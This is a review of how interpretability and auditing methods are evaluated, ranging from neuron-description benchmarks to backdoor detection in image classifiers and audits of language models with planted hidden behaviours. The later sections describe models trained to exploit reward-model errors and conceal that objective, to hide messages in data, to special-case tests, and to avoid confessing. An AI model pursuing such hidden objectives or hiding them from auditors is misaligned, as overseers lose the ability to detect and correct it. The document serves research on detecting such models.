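log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d)

where E is the set of highlighted regions. The first term is high if a person would be likely to use the description for these regions. The second lowers the score of descriptions that people would use for many neurons.

On four networks left out of its training data, MILAN's descriptions scored 0.31 to 0.38 against the human ones, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection. MILAN agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other. This does not mean that it described the neurons better than people did, because its descriptions were shorter and used far fewer different words, which may have kept them close to a typical human answer. If the scoring kept only the best match among the three human descriptions, that would also have raised the result. MILAN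 also made some obvious mistakes, such as calling brass instruments noodle dishes.

Hernandez and colleagues call this comparison a sanity check and argue that the final test is whether descriptions are useful. They tested usefulness in an experiment that does not depend on how an annotator worded a description. They trained a classifier on images that often had the class name written in a corner, then used MILAN's descriptions to find neurons that respond to text. Removing 13 of these neurons raised accuracy on images with misleading text by 4.9 percentage points, from 58.8%. Removing neurons by the same procedure without using the descriptions raised it by less than one point. The researchers chose the number 13 by looking at results on the test images, and choosing it without those results would have raised accuracy by 3.1 points.

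### Functions built for the test

When a generated description disagrees with a human one, the human may be wrong. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, in *FIND* (2023), avoided this problem by building the functions themselves. Their benchmark has three types:

- 1,000 *numeric functions*, such as straight lines and sine waves. Some have added noise, and some return random values over part of their range.
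- 1,000 *string functions*, such as reversing a word or replacing a letter. Most combine two operations.
- 275 *synthetic neural modules*, which imitate parts of a language model. The researchers made them by giving instructions to a language model, Vicuna-13B. In 200 of them, the output measures how closely a word relates to one or two concepts, such as road transport. The other 75 map one thing to another, such as a country to its capital, and two thirds of these have an exception, such as returning "undefined" for South American countries.

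The main method they tested was an *automated interpretability agent*, a language model that chooses inputs, runs the function on them, looks at the outputs and repeats this until it is ready to describe the function. For numeric and string functions, it also writes code that should behave the same way. For the synthetic modules, the researchers compared the agent with a model that saw only the outputs for ten fixed inputs, two of them related to the function. They also tested an agent that started from those ten inputs and could then try more.

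The researchers scored code by running it. Numeric code passed if its mean squared error was below 10% of the function's mean squared value, while string code had to reproduce the outputs exactly. For written descriptions, a second language model picked which of three examples fitted the description, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. GPT-4 did best overall:

| Function and type of answer | Agent | Fixed examples | Agent with examples |
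|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric, code | 33% | – | – |
| String, code | 23% | – | – |
| String, description | 82% | – | – |
| Related concept, description | 56% | 89% | 89% |
| Mapping, description | 78% | 74% | 92% |

Schwettmann and colleagues report that the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately, partly because agents searched too narrowly. They tended to start with words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to spiders or *The New York Times*. The fixed examples largely solved this problem.

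The results for written descriptions are probably too favourable. On string functions, GPT-4 scored 82% for its descriptions but 23% for its code, because using a description to pick one of three examples requires much less precision than reproducing an output with code. The agent also missed nearly all the exceptions in the mappings, but its descriptions of mappings with exceptions scored slightly higher than its descriptions of mappings without exceptions, because only two of the ten test questions concerned the exception.

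Agents in FIND saw only inputs and outputs. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) gave agents access to the inside of 84 small networks built like language models. Earlier researchers had compiled these networks from short programs for tasks such as counting and sorting, then retrained them so that their weights looked more natural while each component kept its known role. Khan and colleagues traced 163 components back to the programs and wrote a description of each. For example, one network computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". An MLP layer marks each "x", and an attention head combines the marks.

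The agents examined a component's activations, proposed a role for it and tested the proposal with interventions such as ablation. With GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, they chose the correct role from five categories for 74% to 79% of components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common category. Their written descriptions averaged only 0.46 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, with half credit for partly correct answers. Incomplete tests or code that did not run caused more failures than poor initial guesses. The benchmark leaves out one well-known circuit because a model might recall the published explanation instead of working it out.

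### Human judges and language-model judges

Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, surveyed how researchers now score such descriptions and found five main approaches:

- predicting a component's activations from the description;
- checking whether inputs that fit the description activate the component more than other inputs do;
- changing the component's activation and checking whether the model's output changes as the description implies;
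- measuring how similar the description is to a known label, usually by converting both texts to lists of numbers and comparing their directions;
- asking people.

Only the similarity measure always needs correct descriptions to compare against. Feldhus and Kopf call for a shared benchmark with agreed "gold" descriptions, and note that human evaluation is less common in this area than in related fields, partly because of its cost. Language models now do much of the judging, so it matters whether people would give the same scores.

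Khan and colleagues had two people rate 68 component descriptions against the answer key and compared these ratings with those of their model judges. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.83 between the two people and 0.76 between people and models. In FIND, three people repeated the judge's multiple-choice task for a sample of functions. The correlation between human and model scores was 0.90 for related concepts and 0.89 for mappings.

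*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) used a task with no written description. A judge sees five short texts, four of which activate an SAE feature, and has to find the one that does not. The researchers did the task themselves for 56 features and averaged 65% correct, where guessing would give 20%. Their scores for individual features correlated at 0.85 with those of Claude Sonnet 3.5. On a smaller set, two people's scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and at 0.86 and 0.69 with the model's. These last figures are rough because there were only three to five questions per feature.

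Other recent checks are harder to interpret. In *C²R* (2026), three people predicted when 30 SAE features would be active, the same task given to the model judge, GPT-5-mini. Their predictions matched the judge's 97.3% of the time, but the resulting scores correlated at only 0.74. A high match rate is easy to reach if most examples have the same obvious answer. *RouterInterp* (2026) found no statistically significant difference between human–human and human–model agreement, but with only two raters per example, the study could have missed a real difference.

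Strong language models seem to be reasonable substitutes for non-expert human judges on these tasks, but a model that agrees with people can also make the same mistakes. When Schwettmann and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare descriptions directly, it treated "transportation" and "road transportation" as the same concept. It also rated "maps countries to capitals" as highly similar to a version with an exception for South America.

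### Correct descriptions that are not in the key

A network may compute something useful that people have no word for. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a channel scores badly if its concept is missing from Broden, even when people would understand that concept. The weak results in the first layer of their network show the effect of this limited vocabulary. Feldhus and Kopf similarly note that labelled text datasets cannot reveal concepts that were not obvious to the labellers.

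People who write their own descriptions aren't limited to a fixed list, but they still tend to choose familiar concepts. If the human label is "text", a method that correctly answers "text on screens" may lose points for being more precise. Functions built for testing have a related weakness, because their designers choose concepts they can already name. A method could do well on FIND's functions involving countries and capitals and still be unable to describe an unfamiliar computation in a real network.

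Paulo and Belrose question whether a feature's meaning must fit into a few words for the feature to be interpretable. In their task, a judge has to recognise the feature's pattern but does not have to name it. This makes the test fairer to features that are hard to put into words, but a feature whose pattern people cannot see would still score no better than chance.

### Labels that fit only the strongest activations

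Many human evaluations, including the rating task in *Network Dissection*, use only the inputs that activate a component most. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the problem with this using six images of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active on the first three, so the correct label is "pet". *Recall* is the share of the neuron's activating images that fit the label, and *precision* is the share of images fitting the label that activate the neuron.

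| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone who sees only the images that activate a neuron can measure recall but not precision, so they cannot tell that a description such as "animal" is too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tested 18 scoring measures by randomly removing half of a correct concept's labels, or by adding enough wrong labels to double the total. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five reliably did, including IoU and the correlation between labels and activations. Recall never fell when wrong labels were added.

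A label can also be too narrow, because weaker activations may have a different meaning. When Paulo and Belrose drew the texts from a feature's strongest activations, people found the odd one out 78% of the time, compared with 65% overall. In another version, all five texts activated the feature, but one activated it at a different strength from the others. With four texts from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest, a language model identified the odd one out 51% of the time. If the feature meant the same thing at every strength, the model should have done no better than the 20% expected from guessing.

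*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan et al., 2025) tested labels for image-model neurons across the full range of activations. Paid raters marked which images fitted each label, and the researchers estimated how well these marks correlated with the neuron's activations. Because few images fit a given label, the researchers showed raters the images likely to be most informative and corrected the estimate for this selection. This sampling method and a better way of combining ratings cut the estimated cost from $108,000 to $720.

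The best of the five methods had average correlations of only 0.18 on one model and 0.15 on the other. Rater mistakes may have lowered these figures, since raters were wrong about 13% of the time in a trial with clear concepts. The two methods that used large language models to write labels did no better overall than simpler ones. The researchers think this is partly because those methods use only the strongest activations and so produce labels that are too specific.

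Before hiring raters, they had compared more methods, using an image-and-text model to score them. On the classifier ResNet-50, MILAN's average correlation was 0.09, lower than the 0.12 for a version of Network Dissection. MILAN had been clearly ahead when Hernandez and colleagues compared methods against human descriptions on different networks. But the people who wrote those descriptions had seen only the 15 images that activated each neuron most strongly, and MILAN was also given only those images.

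## Finding flaws planted in image classifiers

Researchers can also create an answer key by training a flaw into a network. For example, they can paste a yellow star onto some training photographs and relabel those photographs "truck". The network then learns to classify any photograph with the star as a truck. The researchers know the *trigger* (the star) and its effect, so they can score a method on whether it helps people find the star.

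Planting flaws is a technique from security research, where such a flaw is called a *backdoor* or *trojan*. Researchers can also plant a *spurious cue*, a feature that appears with the correct label during training but is unrelated to the object, such as a class number printed in the corner of each photograph.

Ordinary test data does not reveal a backdoor because it doesn't contain the trigger. A network can misclassify every photograph with a yellow star and still score normally on a test set without stars. Many interpretability methods have the same limitation because they explain the network's output for an image that the user supplies. A saliency map, for example, can highlight the star only if that image contains one.

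Like human labels, a list of planted flaws can leave out correct answers. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* on a US government research programme that built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. They found that unaltered models also learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and that some of these work much like planted triggers. These shortcuts often caused false alarms in backdoor detectors.

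### Comparing altered networks with normal ones

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested whether visualisations of an altered network look different from those of normal networks. They compared 24 altered copies of the classifier ResNet-50 with 12 normal copies, which were trained in the same way from different random starting points. They tested four saliency methods and *caricatures*, a kind of feature visualisation. A caricature is a generated image that activates a layer much as a given photograph does.

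For each photograph, they computed an anomaly score:

A = (average distance from the altered network's visualisation to the normal ones) / (average distance between two normal ones)

The distance is an automatic measure of how different two images look to people. If the altered network's visualisation is 0.30 away from the normal networks' visualisations on average, and those are 0.20 away from each other, the score is 1.5. A method detected an altered network if the network's average score over 50 ordinary photographs was higher than every normal network's. The table shows how many networks each method detected.

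| Alteration | Networks | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated gradients | GradCAM | Guided GradCAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, stylised or adversarial training images | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Backdoor | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Class number printed on training images | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One class missing from training | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces blurred in training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

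The alterations in the first row change how a network handles all images. Most also noticeably lower its accuracy on ordinary photographs, so a normal test would have caught them. The backdoors lowered ordinary accuracy by at most one percentage point. For the 14 networks in the other four rows, the five methods made only 26 of 70 possible detections. Some of these results depended on the distance measure. Guided Backpropagation detected four of the six backdoored networks, but with two alternative versions of the measure it detected one and five.

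A visualisation may fail this test and still be accurate. The 50 photographs contained no triggers, and a backdoored network may process such photographs just as a normal one does. If so, an accurate visualisation would look normal too.

A second test avoided this problem by supplying the relevant images. For each altered network, Denain and Steinhardt took 40 ordinary photographs and 40 on which the network behaves unusually, such as ones with the trigger. They used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well the anomaly score separated the two groups. Only 31% of the results were above 0.7, their threshold for acceptable performance, and 54% were between 0.4 and 0.6, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. (Each of the seven layers used for caricatures counts as a separate method here.) When a class was missing from training, only 2 of 33 results exceeded 0.7.

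Backdoors were the main exception. All four saliency methods separated photographs with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly, with areas under the curve of at least 0.94. Integrated gradients reacted strongly to photographs containing the trigger, but it had detected only one of the six backdoored networks from ordinary photographs.

Denain and Steinhardt designed both tests to be easy. The normal networks were unusually similar to each other, and half of the backdoors involved poisoning 30% to 50% of the training data. They therefore treat a failure as strong evidence that a method is not sensitive enough, and a success as weak evidence in its favour. Treating failure as strong evidence is reasonable for the second test, but less so for the first, where there may have been nothing unusual to see.

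### Reconstructing triggers for people to recognise

An investigator who doesn't have the trigger needs a method that can reconstruct it from the network. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether such reconstructions help people identify triggers. They planted 12 known triggers in one ResNet-50, four of each type:

- *Patch* triggers are small pictures pasted into a photograph. A smiley emoji makes the network answer "bullfrog".
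- *Style* triggers change the look of the whole photograph. Giving it the texture of elephant skin makes the network answer "ice cream".
- *Natural feature* triggers are objects that are already in the photograph. A fork makes the network answer "cicada".

Half of the patch and style triggers worked on only one class of image. A green star, for example, made the classifier label wallets as orangutans. The patches and styles produced the wrong label 82% to 100% of the time, and the natural features did so 31% to 43% of the time.

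The researchers first gave 16 saliency methods photographs that already contained a patch, and measured how well their maps matched the patch's position. Only occlusion consistently beat a simple edge detector. This result is compatible with the near-perfect scores in Denain and Steinhardt's second test because the two studies measured different things. A map can change a lot when a trigger appears and still not highlight it.

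The main experiment compared nine methods that generate or select images without an example of the trigger. *TABOR*, a backdoor detection method, searches for a compact pattern that forces the wrong label. Four versions of feature visualisation generate images for either the target class's output or inner neurons that contribute to it, using one of two image encodings, Fourier and CPPN. An *adversarial patch* is a picture optimised to force the label wherever it appears in an image. Two *feature-level* methods produce such patches with an image generator, so the patches look more like real objects. One adjusts the generator's internal activations and the other retrains it. *SNAFUE* starts from generated patches and searches for natural images that the network represents similarly.

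For each trigger, participants saw ten images from one method and chose which of eight options the images resembled, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Each method had its own group of 100 people, and another group saw the images from all nine. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with averages by trigger type calculated from the published scores.

| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All triggers |
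|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Inner neurons, Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Target class, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Inner neurons, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Target class, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Feature-level, adjusted generator | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Feature-level, retrained generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
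| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

The best single method reached 47% and the median method 30%. Seeing the images from all nine methods raised the score to 49%, which was not a statistically significant improvement on the best one. Results varied greatly between triggers of the same type. With the retrained generator, for example, everybody recognised the sandwich but only 1% recognised the fork.

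No method worked for style triggers. TABOR's images were essentially noise, so its 27% may not be a partial success. Casper and colleagues suspect that people who had to choose an option may have picked the right one because the noise happened to resemble it. The comparison between trigger types is also imperfect, because the options were words when the trigger was a natural feature and pictures otherwise.

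In some ways this test was easier than a real investigation. The methods were given the label that the trigger produces, whereas a real investigator might have to search all 1,000 classes. The participants also chose from a short list that always included the answer. But they saw only ten images and could not run their own experiments.

CLIP, a model that matches images with text, could not replace the participants as an automatic judge. Its average confidence in the correct option was no higher than 21% for any method.

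A public competition then tested whether newer methods could do better on the same network. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that one entry, an improved version of the retrained generator, beat the earlier record of 49%. The second-placed entry averaged 45%, based on the scores that Reese and colleagues give. Style triggers remained difficult for all entrants.

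The competition also asked entrants to identify four secret natural feature triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant) by any means, without a list of options. Two of the five entries, the record-setting generator and *TextCAVs*, identified all four. *TextCAVs* measures how strongly a class responds to any concept a user can name, and looks for concepts that affect the altered network but not a normal one. These guesses are better evidence of practical use than the multiple-choice scores, although they came from experts who knew that the triggers were objects and which label each one produced.

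### Telling two near-identical networks apart

In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025), investigators first had to work out which of two networks was compromised, whereas Casper and colleagues' participants knew that their network had a flaw. A "red team" trained pairs of classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For one network in each pair, it added a red triangle to the top left corner of 20% of the training images and labelled them "truck". The two networks' accuracy on ordinary test images differed by only 0.4% on average, and the triangle made the compromised network answer "truck" about 90% of the time. A "blue team" then tried to pick the compromised network, with a 50% chance of being right by guessing.

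The most successful method used the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), a standard way of attacking image classifiers. It changes every pixel by a small amount in the direction that pushes the network towards a chosen wrong answer. The blue team expected a compromised network to be easier to push, and picked the one where the attack worked better. The other methods were:

- adding random noise to images and comparing the loss of performance with that of a clean network;
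- integrated gradients, choosing the network with the larger and more variable errors in its attributions;
- a *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of both networks at once, to find features that only one of them has;
- *MELBO*, which finds the steering vectors that change a network's output most and compares them with those of a clean network.

The red team also gave hints, including colour statistics for the poisoned and clean training data and the fact that trucks made up 28% of the poisoned data instead of the normal 10%.

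| Method | Hint listed | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | None | 82% |
| FGSM | Colours | 80–84% |
| FGSM | Trucks | 100% |
| Integrated gradients | None | 73% (11 of 15) |
| Crosscoder | None | 60% (9 of 15) |
| Random noise | None | 58% |
| Random noise | Trucks | 54% |
| MELBO | None | 43% |

The FGSM results come from 50 pairs and are clearly better than chance. The integrated gradients result is less certain, since guessing would get at least 11 out of 15 right about 6% of the time, and the blue team seems to have found its decision rule by looking at the same pairs. Two results listed without a hint still relied partly on hints. The crosscoder rule used the networks' scores for "truck", and the MELBO setup used a hint that led the team to suspect the colour red.

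The truck hint helped FGSM because the blue team could ignore attacks aimed at the other nine classes. It did not help with random noise, which suggests the noise test was not detecting the backdoor at all.

FGSM, the most accurate method in the study, identified the compromised network but never recovered the triangle. The pixel changes it produced had no recognisable pattern, even in the red channel, so a user would know which network to reject but not what was wrong with it.

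### Behaviours that take words to describe

These studies mostly tested older methods on small classifiers, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current tools work, but their test designs are still useful. The studies showed that researchers can score a method by comparing its findings with a flaw they planted, and that the result depends heavily on what investigators receive at the start, such as an example of the trigger, the target label or a normal network for comparison. They also showed that detecting a flaw and describing it require separate tests.

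A planted image trigger is a simple rule that links one visual pattern to one wrong label. "A fork makes the network output 'cicada'" describes such a rule almost completely, and a multiple-choice question can test whether someone has found it. A language model's behaviour can be much more open-ended. Reese and colleagues describe a model that, after a trigger phrase, answers the user's question correctly and then advertises an invented product. The model wrote new advertisements to suit the question, not just those in its training data. No single output captures this behaviour, so an investigator has to describe it in words, and somebody has to judge whether the description is close enough.

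Methods for finding flaws in image classifiers are hard to transfer to language models. Pixel values can change gradually, so a program can follow the gradient towards a trigger. Text consists of separate tokens, which makes this kind of search harder. When Balappanawar and colleagues moved on to language models, they found few counterparts to their image methods. They made more progress by talking to the models about topics suggested by hints, which is closer to the auditing games researchers now use for language models.

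## Auditing language models for planted hidden behaviours

In 2021, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed an auditing game for language models and argued that success at it would be the best available measure of progress in interpretability. Chris Olah's team at OpenAI was already using an auditing game to judge its progress. In that game, one researcher alters a network, for example to make it classify pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles, and another has to work out what changed.

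Hubinger's version has three participants. A *judge* specifies how the model should behave, for example that it should continue a text as an average internet user would. An *attacker* modifies a model to violate the specification, usually by training it on new data, and tries to get the worst possible violation past the auditor. The *auditor* receives the modified model, including its weights and activations, but not the original model or the attacker's training data. The auditor describes what is wrong, and the judge scores this description against the actual modification. For example, if the attacker trained the model on media from one side of politics, an auditor who reports only that the model brings up politics too often gets a fairly low score, because this is only part of the change.

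The auditor may also run the model on any input. Hubinger considered forbidding this, but wanted evidence that interpretability tools were worth using over ordinary testing. Because testing is allowed, the attacker has to plant a flaw that it is unlikely to trigger. Hubinger was mainly worried about a model that behaves well in every situation its developers can produce but badly in one they cannot. An auditor has to find the flaw wherever the attacker put it, and so cannot concentrate on the parts of the network they understand best, as researchers exploring freely can.

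One commenter pointed out that language models already have many flaws, so an auditor could easily report a real flaw that the attacker had not planted. Hubinger suggested remedies such as planting larger flaws and letting the auditor compare the model's outputs with a baseline model's. The longer-term aim was to automate the auditor, so that one language model would examine another and describe what was wrong with it.

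### A hidden objective and four teams of auditors

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes such a game, which Samuel Marks and colleagues ran with human auditors. The planted flaw was based on how companies train chatbots. People rate a chatbot's responses, a second model called a *reward model* learns to imitate their ratings, and developers then train the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model. If the reward model makes systematic errors, the chatbot may learn to exploit them.

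The red team invented 52 such errors. One was that reward models give high scores to recipes that include chocolate, even for an omelette. The red team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented all 52 errors as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

The researchers trained the model to exploit 47 of the 52 errors and kept the other five as a check, because an objective is harder to verify than a backdoor. The model also exploited errors that it had encountered only in documents, which suggests that it had not just learned 47 separate habits. The only thing the 52 behaviours share is that the documents say reward models rate them highly, so the researchers concluded that the model was pursuing high reward-model scores. At first the model readily disclosed this when asked, so they also trained it never to reveal the reason for these behaviours.

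Four teams investigated the model without knowing how the red team had trained it. Three of them received a representative sample of the training data. After open-ended investigation, each team was told about one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause. To answer correctly, a team had to say that the model exploited reward-model errors and give the full list.

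All three teams with access to the training data submitted a correct answer, and the team without access failed. The successful teams found the small part of the data that described the errors. They could then read the list of errors there, or ask the model what it knew about errors in reward models.

In their search, the auditors catalogued odd responses in ordinary conversation and asked the model to rate its own personality. It gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the opening words of a response as if it were a private note and let the model continue. The model sometimes wrote that it should avoid mentioning reward models.

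The result is strong evidence that access to the training data helped in this game, even though only one team lacked it. The data contained the answer almost word for word, and the full list would have been very hard to reconstruct from conversations. A real model's training data may contain no documents that describe its problem. Anthropic makes the same point and advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance.

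### What the sparse autoencoder contributed

The best-performing team needed only one researcher, who worked for 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The researcher gave the model a sentence describing the assistant as an AI model with potentially concerning behaviours, used the SAE to see which features were active, and looked through the training texts that activated them most strongly. One feature led the researcher to the documents about reward-model errors.

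The SAE gave no advantage over *semantic search*, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query and does not examine the audited model. With the researcher's sentence as the query, semantic search found the documents just as effectively. The SAE result had at first looked like hidden knowledge extracted from the model, but the sentence and the documents were both about AI systems behaving in unintended ways, so similar wording might have been enough to connect them.

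The SAE had a clearer advantage over semantic search when the researchers started from a behaviour, such as the model adding chocolate to an omelette recipe. Semantic search for that recipe finds other recipes in the training data. But the SAE features active while the model writes it include some for reward-model errors as well as those for cooking. The researchers switched the reward-model features on and off and confirmed that these features help cause the model to add chocolate, which a search of the training data can't show.

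This second result is the better argument for SAEs, but it comes from an analysis by people who already knew the answer. An auditor without that knowledge would have had to pick out the relevant features from the rest. Anthropic concludes that the work does not yet show whether interpretability is valuable for audits in practice.

Games with human auditors are also hard to repeat, because auditors cannot play again once they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same game to a language-model agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. The agent succeeded in 13% of attempts. Its weaknesses included a tendency to fixate on early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic's later audits with natural language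 autoencoders succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, without any training data to search.

### AuditBench: 14 behaviours in 56 models

A tool that works on one planted objective might fail on most others. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore built a collection of 56 models for automated audits. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 planted behaviours:

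- Five concern the model's manner. It flatters the user, tries to make the user emotionally attached, becomes much peppier as a conversation goes on, agrees with users who are wrong, or defends the dignity of inanimate objects.
- Six distort the information it gives. It promotes itself, favours Russia's geopolitical interests, expresses scepticism about specific AI regulations, invents citations on AI safety, withholds information from users who might harm animals, or gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.
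- Three appear in technical work. It writes code that merely returns the answers expected by the tests, builds exploitable weaknesses into reward functions, or hides messages about AI welfare in synthetic data.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In *transcript distillation*, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, they trained it on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. The training data at this stage describes the behaviour but contains no demonstrations of it.

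Many models then described their own behaviour when asked about hidden goals, which would have made the audits too easy. In a March 2026 summary, Sheshadri and colleagues reported confession rates of about 51% for models trained on documents and 9% for those trained on conversations. To reduce these rates, they used an automated program to provoke confessions and a language model to rewrite the responses without them.

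They used the rewritten responses in two ways. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to imitate them. *Kahneman-Tversky optimisation* (KTO) also uses the original confessions, as examples of what the model should avoid. KTO worked better and reduced the confession rate to about 1–2%. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession gives 56 models.

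### The agent and its tools

The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It can always chat with the audited model and set its *system prompt*, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, then submits up to ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the guesses with the true description, and the agent succeeds if any guess matches.

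The researchers tested chat alone and 12 additional tools, one at a time. They ran each of these 13 configurations 16 times on each of the 56 models, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

Four of the tools are black-box. *Prefilling* lets the agent write the first words of the model's response. *User sampling* makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own. *Text completion* makes the model continue a text without any chat format. *Petri*, an automated auditing program, held several hundred conversations with each model beforehand, and the agent can read summaries of the 50 most suspicious ones.

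Prefilling, user sampling and text completion also have *scaffolded* versions, in which a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at once. The agent can give this model a hint, and it receives all the results together.

The other five tools are white-box, and two of them use steering vectors. The researchers computed one vector from honest and dishonest responses, and the other from ordinary openings and openings that tend to draw out a confession. The remaining three tools apply an SAE, the logit lens or an activation oracle to the model's activations on 50 fixed prompts. Automatic filters discard much of the SAE and logit lens output before it reaches the agent.

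### Success rates with and without the tools

Chat alone was enough in about a third of the runs. The table shows the overall success rates Sheshadri and colleagues report for individual tools.

| Tool added to chat | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Black-box | 51.6% |
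| The same three without scaffolding | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

With chat alone, the agent's success rate varied widely between behaviours. It reliably identified flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion, which appear in ordinary responses, and it found the animal welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs. Finding only these four behaviours every time would give an overall score of 4/14, or 29%. Most of the failures involved behaviours that appear only in particular circumstances.

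The benefit of the white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the audited model:

| Behaviour planted with | Training against confession | Average of the five white-box tools compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | 6.7 points higher (46.9% and 40.2%) |
| Conversations | SFT | Within 1 point (both about 34%) |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points lower |

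These differences almost cancel out, so across all 56 models the white-box tools were on average no better than chat alone. Steering towards honesty partly explains this poor result. Without it, the published figures imply an average of 38% to 39% for the other four white-box tools, slightly above chat alone and well below the scaffolded tools. Activation oracles and the steering vector based on confessions did best of the white-box tools. In the first group of models in the table, each beat chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviours.

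Even the gain of 6.7 points is less certain than the number of runs suggests. Each group contains only 14 models, so a tool gains 7 points by always finding one behaviour that the agent would otherwise always miss. The researchers also chose the steering strengths and filter settings using 12 of the models with SFT training against confession, and the results include those 12. This may have given the white-box tools a small advantage in the group where they helped.

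The best black-box tool, scaffolded text completion, also worked much better on models trained on documents. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on those models with SFT and 82.6% with KTO. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of about 31% on models trained on conversations. A model trained on documents about PRISM-4 may reproduce parts of them when it continues plain text, so the tool probably recovers some of the training data. As in the game with human auditors, access to documents that describe the behaviour makes the audit much easier. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow training may leave unusually readable traces in a model.

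The hardest models were those trained on conversations and then with KTO. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, compared with 51.3% on document-trained models with SFT. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. If the benchmark had included only document-trained models with SFT, most of the tools would have looked useful.

One document-trained model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs. With the SAE, it saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked the model about AI policy, and succeeded in eight runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion, neither of which requires access to the model's internals.

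Scaffolded user sampling helped with the model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, but no white-box tool did. When the model had to write the user's messages, it often produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, as in its training data. The agent then tested whether the model treated people from different companies differently, and succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted the behaviour.

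### Why useful output did not always help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, running each one on a fixed set of inputs. Claude Haiku 4.5 read all of the output and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. Separately, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the correct answer, and it judged whether each piece of output would have pointed an auditor towards it. Some tools produced good evidence in these tests but did not improve the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the *tool-to-agent gap*, and they examined the agent's runs to find out why it occurs.

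The agent often hardly used the tool it was given, and in two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, it never called it. Scaffolded text completion reliably reveals certain behaviours in the document-trained models, but with the plain version the agent found them in only about 15% of runs. When the agent had prefilling, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway. The scaffolded versions help because a second language model chooses the inputs for the agent.

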